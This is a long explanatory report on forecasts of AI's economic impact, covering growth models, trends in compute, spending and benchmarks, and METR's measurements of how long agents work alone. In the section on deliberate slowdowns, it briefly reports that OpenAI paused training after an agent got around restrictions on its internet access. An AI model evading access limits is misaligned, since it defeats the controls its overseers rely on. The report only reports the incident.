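They conclude that explosive growth by the end of the century is about as likely as not, if AI comes to automate nearly everything. They think it could take as long as 30 to 40 years to get from AI first affecting growth to full automation. A transition that slow would make little difference to a forecast that ends in 2100, but it would rule out most of the effect before 2046.

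### Acemoglu's multiplication

The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a tiny number in 2024 by multiplying three fractions:

**Productivity gain = share of tasks that AI affects × share of those that are profitable to automate × average cost saving**

Suppose, for illustration, that AI affects 20% of tasks, weighted by their importance in the economy, that a quarter of those are worth automating within ten years, and that AI cuts the cost of each by 15%. Multiplying these fractions gives a small gain over the decade, 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.75%. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports Acemoglu's own result as less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, which is less than 1% in ten years.

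All three fractions are based on AI far weaker than powerful AI. Powerful AI could do almost any task that people do on a computer, so the share of tasks affected would be much higher. The profitable share would rise too, because firms would no longer need to redesign a job around a tool that does only part of it. Savings would also be larger, since a cheap AI accountant could save nearly all of the cost of an accountant's work, instead of just some of the accountant's time.

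Suppose instead that AI can do half of all tasks, that firms use it for all of those tasks within ten years, and that it cuts the cost of each by 90%. Total costs would fall by 45%. The same people and machines could then produce about 1.8 times as much, if those that AI displaced were just as useful elsewhere. That would add roughly 6 percentage points to annual growth for a decade.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel redid Acemoglu's calculation with different data and got 0.7 percentage points a year, at least seven times his figure. The method covers only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks and has no term for discoveries, which are the main thing Amodei and Karnofsky expect from AI.

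So Acemoglu's estimate is best read as a forecast for a decade in which powerful AI doesn't arrive. It is of little use for predicting what happens if powerful AI does arrive. The multiplication is also an approximation that holds only for small changes. When AI takes over a large share of the economy, the result depends heavily on the tasks that AI doesn't do.

### Bottlenecks, worked through

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can stand in for another. If it is zero, tasks are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. If it is one or above, unlimited AI in any single task would make total output unlimited, which is hard to believe for a task like spell-checking. If it is between zero and one, extra work on one task raises total output, but only up to a limit.

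The arithmetic is simplest when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. In an economy of many equally important tasks, output then equals 1 divided by the average of (1 ÷ work) across all tasks. When each task gets one unit of work, output is 1. If AI does unlimited work in a share s of the tasks, 1 ÷ work falls to zero for those tasks, so the average falls to 1 − s and output rises to 1/(1 − s).

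That result assumes that displaced workers don't move to other tasks and produce nothing more. If they all move to the remaining tasks and are just as good at them, each of those tasks gets 1/(1−s) times as much work as before, and output rises to 1/(1−s)² times its original level.

| Share of tasks automated | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers move | Yearly growth if it takes 10 years | Yearly growth if it takes 20 years |
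|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 7 to 15% | 4 to 7% |
| 75% | 4 times | 16 times | 15 to 32% | 7 to 15% |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 26 to 58% | 12 to 26% |

Automating the last tasks adds by far the most to output. If workers move to the tasks that remain, automating the first half of the economy multiplies output by 4, and going from 50% to 90% multiplies it by another 25. Steady automation therefore produces slow growth for a long time and then very fast growth near the end. This is why Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only once AI has taken over the vast majority of tasks.

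Unlimited AI is an exaggeration, because computing hardware limits how much AI can run. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the computing hardware that existed in 2023 could have run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force.

The result also depends heavily on the elasticity. Automating 90% of tasks multiplies output by about 3 to 27 at an elasticity of 0.3, by 10 to 100 at 0.5, and by more than 200 at 0.7, even if nobody changes jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 0.45 to 0.87 plausible, based on studies of how easily American firms replace labour with capital. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

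Those studies measure the elasticity between labour and capital, but the formula uses the elasticity between tasks. When wages rise, a firm can automate another task, so over time it can replace labour with capital fairly easily even if no task can substitute for another. The elasticity between tasks could therefore be well below the one measured, which favours the lower figure. Nobody has measured the elasticity between tasks in an economy where most tasks are automated.

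### AI that works only at a computer

Powerful AI might well arrive before robots that can do most physical work. Jones and Tonetti work out what AI could add if it did all the work a person can do remotely on a computer, but nothing else.

In one model, about two-thirds of GDP goes to labour and half of that pays for cognitive work, so AI takes over tasks that make up a third of the economy. Even if AI's productivity in those tasks is infinite, GDP rises by only about 18%, less than the world economy normally grows in six years. Yet AI that did only slightly more work would pass Karnofsky's wage test for transformative AI.

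Higher elasticities give much larger gains. Output rises by 50% at an elasticity of 0.5 and more than triples at 0.75. According to Conversable Economist, Jones assumes in a later article that cognitive work makes up half of the economy's inputs and still finds a gain of only 19%, which would arrive over a few decades.

The 18% estimate also depends on displaced office workers producing nothing elsewhere. If the resources now spent on cognitive work moved into the rest of the economy and were just as productive there, the gain would be about 78%, by Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for workers who move. That is too high, because accountants would need time to retrain as electricians, and then tools and buildings to work with. For a given elasticity, the actual gain is presumably between the two estimates.

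More importantly, the calculation holds everything else constant, so it leaves out what millions of AI researchers would discover, and in particular whether they could design cheap, capable robots. Such robots could let AI automate the other two-thirds of the economy. Without them, expert-level AI might transform medicine and mathematics while economic growth stayed fairly ordinary.

### Jones and Tonetti's growth paths

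To see how fast that might happen, Jones and Tonetti look at the pace of automation so far. They had ChatGPT list around 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each task in different years. They combined these estimates with official data on output, labour and capital, and assumed that firms tend to automate the tasks in which labour is most expensive.

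They find that since 1950, machines in American private business have improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Automation helps mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened, however much machines improved at the tasks they already did.

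They then build these findings into a growth model in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation, and run it forward in two versions:

- **AI continues past patterns.** Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060 incomes are 13% higher than they would have been at a constant 2%.
- **AI breaks with the past.** Machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap with people is 9.5 percentage points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Before 2060 income goes to infinity, unless people have to keep doing some essential tasks forever.

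A single number summarises the strength of the feedback between ideas and automation, and growth explodes if it is above 1. Jones and Tonetti get 0.95 for the first version, which puts the economy of the past 70 years just below that threshold, and 2.06 for the second. Even in the first version, growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, but it would take so long to get there that nobody alive today would notice much change.

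Weak links, Jones and Tonetti's name for bottlenecks, also delay the explosion in the fast version. A simple equation with the same feedback and starting growth rate explodes after 23 years, compared with about 40 for the full model.

The paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers are still changing. In a talk in May 2026, Jones showed newer runs in which the slow version hardly changed but the fast one sped up. Growth in the fast version now reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that criticises the model. That is within the range of 10 to 20% that Amodei thinks possible, and far below 30%.

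The historical part relies heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of the rate of automation. If the true rate was half the estimate, the advantage of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti publish this check themselves, and it makes the slow version much less certain than its smooth curves make it look.

The blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 and attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones and Tonetti to different expectations about robots. Jones and Tonetti doubt that machines will soon be able to care for a dementia patient overnight, rewire an old building or run a kindergarten. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people at any such task that growth requires by about 2030. Once people are no longer the weak links, it no longer matters how much a shortage of human labour would hold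 back the rest of the economy.

Predicting 2030 looks far too confident, because it depends on progress in office tasks carrying over to physical ones, and a few impressive robot demonstrations don't establish that. But the diagnosis seems right, because capable robots would change the model's forecasts for 2046 more than almost anything else.

### What agency adds: Tool World and Agent World

The models so far treat AI as a way to automate tasks, without specifying whether it acts alone. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report, compares two scenarios for 2025 to 2045 that differ on this point. In Tool World, AI only helps human researchers. In Agent World, AI agents can also do research and ordinary work by themselves, and from some year between 2026 and 2030 their number can start to grow faster as computing gets cheaper.

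Sytsma can't know how productive an agent would be or how much hardware it would need, so he runs the model 1,000 times with different values. Depending on the run, a worker agent does the work of 1 to 10 people. Both worlds start from the same economy, modelled on that of the United States.

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average growth a year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth a year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
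| Average GDP in 2045, with Tool World as 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 3.55 |

Agency adds 3.8 percentage points of growth a year on average, and the gap appears within 10 to 15 years in most runs. The 3.55 in the table overstates growth in the typical run because a few runs with very high growth pull the average up. After 20 years, an economy growing at the median rate of 4.6% is only about 1.65 times as large as one growing at 2.0%.

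Agents raise growth most when they take over almost all research. In runs where they make up at least 90% of researchers, growth in 2045 is 25 or more percentage points higher than in Tool World. They add little to growth in runs where they make up less than a quarter. The best predictor of the gap between the two worlds is how many agents a given amount of hardware can run, which Sytsma varies by a factor of 1,000.

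The design of the comparison favours agents. Sytsma assumes that they are safe and do what people want, and that firms deploy them without disruption. The agents, which include robots, can replace any worker, and each is at least as productive as the average person. Tools help only with research, so software that let a nurse or a builder do twice as much would not directly raise output in Tool World. Sytsma calls the result unsurprising, since he built Tool World so that the human population limits its growth.

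The 3.8 percentage points are therefore an estimate of what agency could add if everything went well. The typical run still gives growth of less than 5% a year, even though it includes robots and leaves no essential tasks to people. Hardware limits growth in these runs because the economy can't make enough of it in 20 years to run the agents that explosive growth would need.

Sytsma also calculates that Tool World's extra safety would make up for the lost output if it were worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of current GDP, depending on how much one dislikes risk. He considers this a fairly low threshold when the danger is a catastrophe.

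### Why growth data can't settle the argument

AI optimists and economists often misunderstand each other, which *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. The optimists expect AI to change growth within years, while economists publish papers in which output is 4% higher by 2040. Growth models are useful because they show which assumptions lead to each result. Jones and Tonetti's equations give either 2.5% growth in 2075 or infinite income before 2060, depending mainly on how fast machines are assumed to improve.

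These models can't be used to tell which of those beliefs is true, and waiting for better growth statistics may not help. Jones and Tonetti ran the slow version of their model with three different endings, and the growth paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years. In the long run, growth falls to 0.5% if people keep 3% of tasks forever, explodes if machines eventually take all of them, and keeps rising if the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

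The most important unknowns for a 2046 deadline are how much of a job AI can finish without help, how much hardware it needs to do so, and when robots can do physical work at a reasonable price. The best evidence on these engineering questions comes from measuring the machines.

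## Trends in computing power, spending and benchmark scores

The computing power that goes into AI models and the models' test scores are both fairly easy to measure, and both have risen fast for over a decade. People who think powerful AI is near mostly argue that a few more years of the same growth will bring AI to the level of top experts.

### The argument in two forms

Amodei and his co-founders at Anthropic were among the first to document scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. In January 2026 he wrote that more computing power and more training tasks make AI predictably better at essentially every cognitive skill Anthropic can measure. Models had struggled with primary-school arithmetic three years earlier, but by then some of the strongest engineers he knew were leaving almost all their coding to AI. He wrote that AI would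 be better than people at essentially everything within a few years if the trend continued, though he said this was not certain. By June he was more confident, writing that powerful AI would probably arrive if the scaling laws held for another one or two years.

His forecast slipped by about a year in 19 months. In November 2024 he said that judging the trend by eye pointed to 2026 or 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?*. His wording in June 2026 points to between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The Hürriyet article also reported a growing belief in Silicon Valley that progress was levelling off, which has held up less well than his forecast.

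The last step in Amodei's argument is weak. Scaling laws describe only prediction error, or how badly a model guesses the next piece of text. This error falls by a steady amount each time computing power grows tenfold. Nobody has a law for how low the error must fall before a model can run a research project alone for a week, so for that step Amodei has to rely on the skills he has watched improve.

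80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which this career-advice charity updated in October 2026, makes the argument in more detail. It names four ways in which developers have turned computing power into ability:

- **Pretraining:** the model learns to predict vast amounts of text.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the model tries problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct ones.
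- **Thinking time:** the model reasons for longer before it answers.
- **Agent software:** developers give the model a memory and tools, so that it can carry out long tasks.

When pretraining seemed to stall in 2024, reinforcement learning was just taking off, and 80,000 Hours expects at least one more new method of improving AI by 2030. But the money, chips, electricity and researchers behind AI progress can't keep growing at current rates much beyond then. Progress will slow unless AI becomes good enough by about 2030 to pay for its own improvement and do much of the research.

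Barring a major pause, 80,000 Hours very roughly estimates a 40% chance of AI with transformative effects in the next few years, a 30% chance of a slower path that gets there before 2036, and a 30% chance of everything else. It says these figures can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day, so they mean little more than "quite likely, but not certain".

### How fast the inputs are growing

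Most of the current growth rates come from *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates that the research organisation Epoch AI last updated on 5 November 2026.

| What is growing | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power used to train a leading language model | 5 times, since 2020 |
| Cost of training | 3.5 times |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023 |
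| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5 times, since 2023 |

Epoch AI gives a plausible range of 4 to 6 times for the first row. The recent part of that trend is less certain. The largest training run Epoch AI names, for xAI's Grok 4, dates from mid-2025, and 80,000 Hours thinks pretraining has grown somewhat more slowly since newer methods began to work better.

Algorithmic efficiency is the performance that AI methods get from a given amount of computing power. 80,000 Hours estimates that it increases tenfold every two years, or about threefold a year, but the uncertainty is large. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to efficiency multiplying by 1.8 to 5.3 each year.

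Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to figures compiled by the Financial Times. Spending 1.77 times as much on chips with 1.49 times the performance per dollar buys about 2.6 times as much computing power, close to the 2.5 times in the table.

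Training runs have therefore been growing about twice as fast as the supply of chips. One reason is that the length of a run has been increasing by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI expects this to stop around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile. The other reason is that Anthropic and OpenAI have been increasing their computing power faster than the world as a whole. They still have some room to do so because others hold most of the world's AI computing power, but within a few years the two companies may hold so much of it that they can grow only as fast as chip production.

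### Fifty thousand times, or eighty-one

Forecasters multiply raw computing power by efficiency to get what they call effective compute. If computing power grows 5 times a year and efficiency 3 times, effective compute grows 15 times a year, or about 50,000 times in four years. That is about a sixth of the increase of roughly 300,000 times that 80,000 Hours estimates between GPT-2 and GPT-4. GPT-2 could barely keep to a topic for a few paragraphs, while GPT-4 beat most high-school students in college entrance exams. If computing power stops growing and efficiency continues to triple each year, the four-year gain is only 81 times.

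| Growth in computing power | Growth in efficiency | Gain in four years | Time to gain 50,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 3 times a year | 50,000 times | 4 years |
| 2.5 times | 3 times | 3,200 times | 5.4 years |
| 1.5 times | 3 times | 410 times | 7.2 years |
| None | 3 times | 81 times | 9.9 years |
| 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 26 times | 13.3 years |

The estimated 81-fold gain is probably too high, because researchers need computers to test new methods, and efficiency would improve more slowly without new computers. The estimate also depends heavily on how fast efficiency is assumed to improve. The gain would be about 11-fold if efficiency rose 1.8 times a year, and nearly 800-fold if it rose 5.3 times a year.

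Slower growth causes less delay than one might expect. Even at the rate in the last row, growth from the end of 2026 reaches 50,000 times in early 2040. If the world then needs five years to change, AI must arrive by 2041 to transform it by 2046, so this is just in time. The slowdown that 80,000 Hours describes would therefore invalidate a forecast for 2030 but leave one for 2046 largely unchanged. All this assumes that 50,000 times is enough, and nobody knows whether it is.

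### One score from many tests

No single test covers the whole period, since early models fail the hard tests and recent ones get nearly everything right on the easy ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this in the way exam boards compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI assigns each model one number for ability, C, and each benchmark one number for difficulty, D, and another for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, a. It then picks the values that best fit all the known results, using the formula

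**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))**

On Epoch AI's scale, a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on that benchmark. Results from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so the scale can continue upwards when a benchmark becomes too easy. Epoch AI set the units arbitrarily by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so a rise from 150 to 165 doesn't mean that a model is 10% more capable.

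On this scale, Epoch AI gives GPT-4 (March 2023) about 126 points, GPT-5 (August 2025) 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) 167. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't use this kind of reasoning. The rise showed no sign of levelling off by November 2026.

The ECI has risen in a straight line while the inputs behind it grew exponentially, so its rise could slow if growth in those inputs slows. If the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, cutting growth in effective compute from 15 to 4.5 times a year would cut the rise in the ECI from 14 to about 8 points a year. The index also has no threshold for powerful AI. At the current rate the best model would score about 220 in 2030, but nobody can tell from that score whether the model could run a laboratory.

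### FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard math problems. The easiest quarter of the original set resembles Olympiad questions, and the hardest quarter would usually require a specialist in the relevant field. In Epoch AI's first tests, the best model solved 2% of the problems. In December 2024, OpenAI claimed that its o3 model solved 25%, but some people questioned that result because OpenAI had been involved in creating the benchmark.

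Epoch AI added a still harder set, Tier 4, in July 2025. The best score at launch was about 5% of 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and it later solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved. The two scores are for different versions of the test, because in June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some early failures may therefore have been correct answers to faulty questions, but this could explain only part of such a large rise.

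The speed of progress surprised even people who expected it to be fast. In August 2025, the 80,000 Hours writer forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many academic fields, also began to rise quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4o got about 3%, the best model at the end of 2024 about 9%, and the best system of February 2025 about 25%. That system could search the web, so not all of the jump came from a better model. The organisers cut the exam from 3,000 questions to 2,500 after its release, which makes the earliest scores hard to compare with later ones.

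### What a perfect score leaves open

Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. They also report evidence that questions from widely used benchmarks have leaked into models' training data, so a high score can partly reflect memorization.

A more basic limitation of Tier 4 is that it tests AI on the kind of problem where progress should be fastest. Each problem has a clear question and an answer that software can check. Reinforcement learning works best under these conditions, and companies can train on thousands of similar problems. Much paid work, by contrast, involves working out what the problem is, persuading colleagues, and finding out months later whether a decision was right.

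Real discoveries are better evidence of AI's abilities than test scores. Epoch AI now has a collection of 50 unsolved research problems whose solutions a program can check, and AI had solved six by September 2026. In October OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs that a computer can verify, though OpenAI warned that others could contain errors. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation for these results. But a proof, unlike a cancer treatment, can be checked without running an experiment.

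In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin argues that one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI is how much the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy work matters. 80,000 Hours replies that AI is also improving quickly at messy work, but from a lower starting point. If this is right, the gap delays powerful AI by only some years. Tests of agents on long tasks provide more direct evidence on this question than any exam can.

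### Chips, electricity and money

A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so companies have already started on most of the large ones that will open before the end of 2028. This makes the near future fairly predictable. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, which would be growth of roughly 2.2 times a year. Unless a larger site opens first, companies that want training runs to grow fivefold will have to spread them over several sites.

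Chips look like the tightest limit after that. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, and until recently it used most of its advanced capacity for mobile phones. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips now take up around half of that capacity. Their share can double only once more before TSMC has to build new factories, which need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Even if ASML makes as many machines as it can, chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improve by 30% a year, computing power would grow by about 50% a year, the rate in the third row of the table above. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of it, so a memory shortage would delay finished processors.

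A shortage of electricity seems easier to solve with money. At current sales rates, AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and ten times as many chips would use at least 40%. The country would have to build many power stations, and planning rules or a shortage of skilled workers could delay them. But electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could afford to pay two or three times today's price for it.

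Money is a harder limit than it was a year ago. If capital spending kept growing by 77% a year from $1 trillion, it would reach nearly $10 trillion in four years, a little under a tenth of today's world output. That would make sense only if AI were earning trillions. AI companies' revenue is at least tripling each year, but lenders are becoming choosier. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), a December article in a Hungarian business newspaper, puts this year's borrowing for AI at over $500 billion. The largest technology companies borrowed $279 billion of that, more than two and a half times their total for 2025. Over three months, the extra interest lenders demand rose by 1.78 percentage points for Oracle and 5.57 for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips.

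AI developers themselves depend on this money. OpenAI may spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, a shortfall about 80% larger than it had forecast, according to the same article. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and only 27% of that went on serving paying customers. Most of the rest went on training, research and free users. If investors became less willing to fund them, companies could cut training and research without losing sales, so progress might slow well before revenue fell.

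### Data, and Ord's expected slowdown

In 2024 many people expected developers to run out of text to train on. Reinforcement learning has eased that problem, because a model can attempt 100,000 math problems and its developers can train the next model on the correct solutions. This method works best where answers are easy to check.

In an early 2026 interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei gives a 90% chance that a "country of geniuses" will exist within ten years. He reserves about 5% for disasters such as an invasion of Taiwan, and another 5% for the possibility that AI never fully masters tasks without checkable answers, such as planning a mission to Mars or making a discovery like CRISPR. The second 5% seems low, given that such tasks are central to his definition of powerful AI. He justifies it by saying that skills learned on checkable tasks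 already carry over to others, but he doesn't say how far.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". His essays, listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, make two main points. The first is that reinforcement learning is inefficient. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every word it predicts, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of words and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. The second is that much of the recent improvement came from letting models think for longer, which adds a cost every time the model is used, whereas a company pays for training once and can spread that cost over all its customers.

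In one extreme case, OpenAI says, its models produced more than 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) while working on one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems. A person thinking at 300 tokens a minute, the pace that 80,000 Hours assumes for human thought, would need about 2,800 working years to produce 100 billion.

The best reply to Ord is that running costs fall quickly. Better methods have made a given level of performance about ten times cheaper to reach every two years, and developers can train a new model on answers that an older one took a long time to produce. Pretraining also still improves models. 80,000 Hours attributes the unusually strong results of Anthropic's Mythos model mainly to a larger pretraining run. Amodei told Patel that reinforcement learning now shows the same regular gains as pretraining across a wide variety of tasks.

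That last point doesn't really rebut Ord's argument, because the gains Amodei describes are logarithmic, with each further improvement taking several times as much training as the one before. Companies could multiply reinforcement learning quickly when it was a tiny share of training. 80,000 Hours itself says it now makes up most of training, so it can grow only as fast as training as a whole. The slowdown Ord predicts therefore seems likely unless someone finds a new method. The ECI's steady rise through 2026 doesn't contradict him, because he predicted that the slowdown would start in 2027.

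### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2022 that language models could not learn how the physical world works. He said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within months, GPT-3.5 could answer a question about this example with some consistency, and GPT-4 answered it easily.

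LeCun had picked a bad example, but his objection doesn't depend on it. Describing what happens to a cup on a table is much easier than getting a robot to clear the table. In September 2026 he still held that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, but in 2025 he had said that some other method might get there in "several years". Amodei's definition of powerful AI allows for a different design, so LeCun's views give little support to the idea that it will take until 2046.

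Leading models now learn from more than text. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, used only images of the screen to finish the video game Pokémon FireRed in 50 hours, which is around human level. Playing a video game is still far from handling real objects, but AI does not need a body to be powerful.

A related and seemingly stronger objection is that people learn from far less data than models do and keep learning at work. Patel argues to Amodei that a system that could learn as people do would not need specially built training exercises to use a spreadsheet or a web browser. Amodei agrees that this is a puzzle. He answers that a model starts out blank, while evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, so training has to supply some of what evolution gave people. Once trained, he says, a model learns well from whatever fits in its working memory, which can hold about a million tokens.

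A million tokens is about as much text as several long books. An experienced employee knows more than that about the job, and much of it isn't written down. Developers may overcome this limitation with larger memories or with models that keep learning after training. If they don't, AI could pass every exam and still need a person to supervise most long projects.

### Slowing down on purpose

The trends also depend on companies wanting to continue them, and in 2026 it became less certain that they would. In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, while it improved its security and monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold at that point. That run resumed at the end of the month. In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models,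 after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access.

In September, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and he would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January. He still considers a full halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first.

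Anthropic's six-week pause matters in a race where the leading American companies are usually a few months apart, but it barely affects a forecast for 2036. Its smaller research projects are continuing in the meantime, as UA.News points out in *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), and chip factories don't stop, so the company can make up some of the lost time afterwards. Moving staff may slow Anthropic more than the pause does. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company is transferring over 100 people, including senior technical leaders, to safety projects, on top of dozens who have already moved from teams that make its models more capable.

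Legislation could have a much larger effect. Amodei wants American law to require independent testing before companies train or deploy advanced models, to limit how far AI may be used to improve AI, and to block models above certain levels of capability until safety catches up. If that block became law and safety research went badly, powerful AI could be delayed by years. Unless the block also covered China, whose models Amodei puts 6 to 12 months behind, the delay might last only until Chinese companies caught up.

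OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing a milder, flexible limit on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Such a limit would still allow any number of copies of an AI at the level of top experts.

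## Tests of how well AI agents work on their own

Millions of copies of an AI would be far less useful if a person had to check on each one every hour. Amodei's definition of powerful AI requires a system that can work alone for days or weeks. Exams can't measure this ability, so researchers give agents whole tasks and measure how long a task they can finish alone.

### How METR measures a time horizon

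The best-known measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its main measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes with a chosen success rate, where "length" means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR works it out in five steps:

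1. Its staff collect tasks, mostly in software engineering and AI research, that take people anywhere from a few seconds to many hours.
2. They time people with the relevant expertise on these tasks, and estimate the time for tasks that nobody has attempted.
3. An agent attempts the same tasks, and software scores the results.
4. The staff fit an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time.
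5. They read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

One way to write the curve is

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)**

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, has a 50% horizon of 214 minutes and an 80% horizon of 32 minutes, which makes k about 0.73. The formula then gives it a 38% chance on a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, and a 32% chance on a ten-hour task. Success fades slowly, so a model can sometimes finish tasks far beyond its horizon and also fail at much shorter ones.

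An agent's horizon is measured by how long tasks take a human. An agent with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in a fraction of that time.

The time a task takes a person is a useful measure because it predicts well whether a model will fail at it. METR (2025) suggests that agents often have the skills and knowledge for each step but struggle to string many steps together, a weakness that would stop an AI from working alone for a week.

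### From four minutes to at least 16 hours

Time horizons have grown greatly since 2023. The figures below come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updates as it tests new models.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| o1 | December 2024 | 38 minutes | 6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 32 minutes |
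| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |

In January, METR (2026) calculated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Growth seems to have sped up, but the choice of tasks affects the result. METR had just enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and doing so while including fewer models cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Changing the software that runs the tests made much less difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, had a horizon of 56 minutes on the old software and 57 on the new.

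The longest time horizon estimates are the least certain. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, few are left that could show its limit. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The top of that range is nearly four doublings above the bottom, or more than a year of progress at recent rates. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks.

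A doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks using results from 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while longer tasks get steadily harder with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

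The easy stretch alone doesn't seem to explain the speed-up, because horizons kept growing quickly after models passed through it in 2023 and 2024. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.5, both beyond the easy stretch, the horizon grew about eightfold in just under a year, doubling every four months or slightly less.

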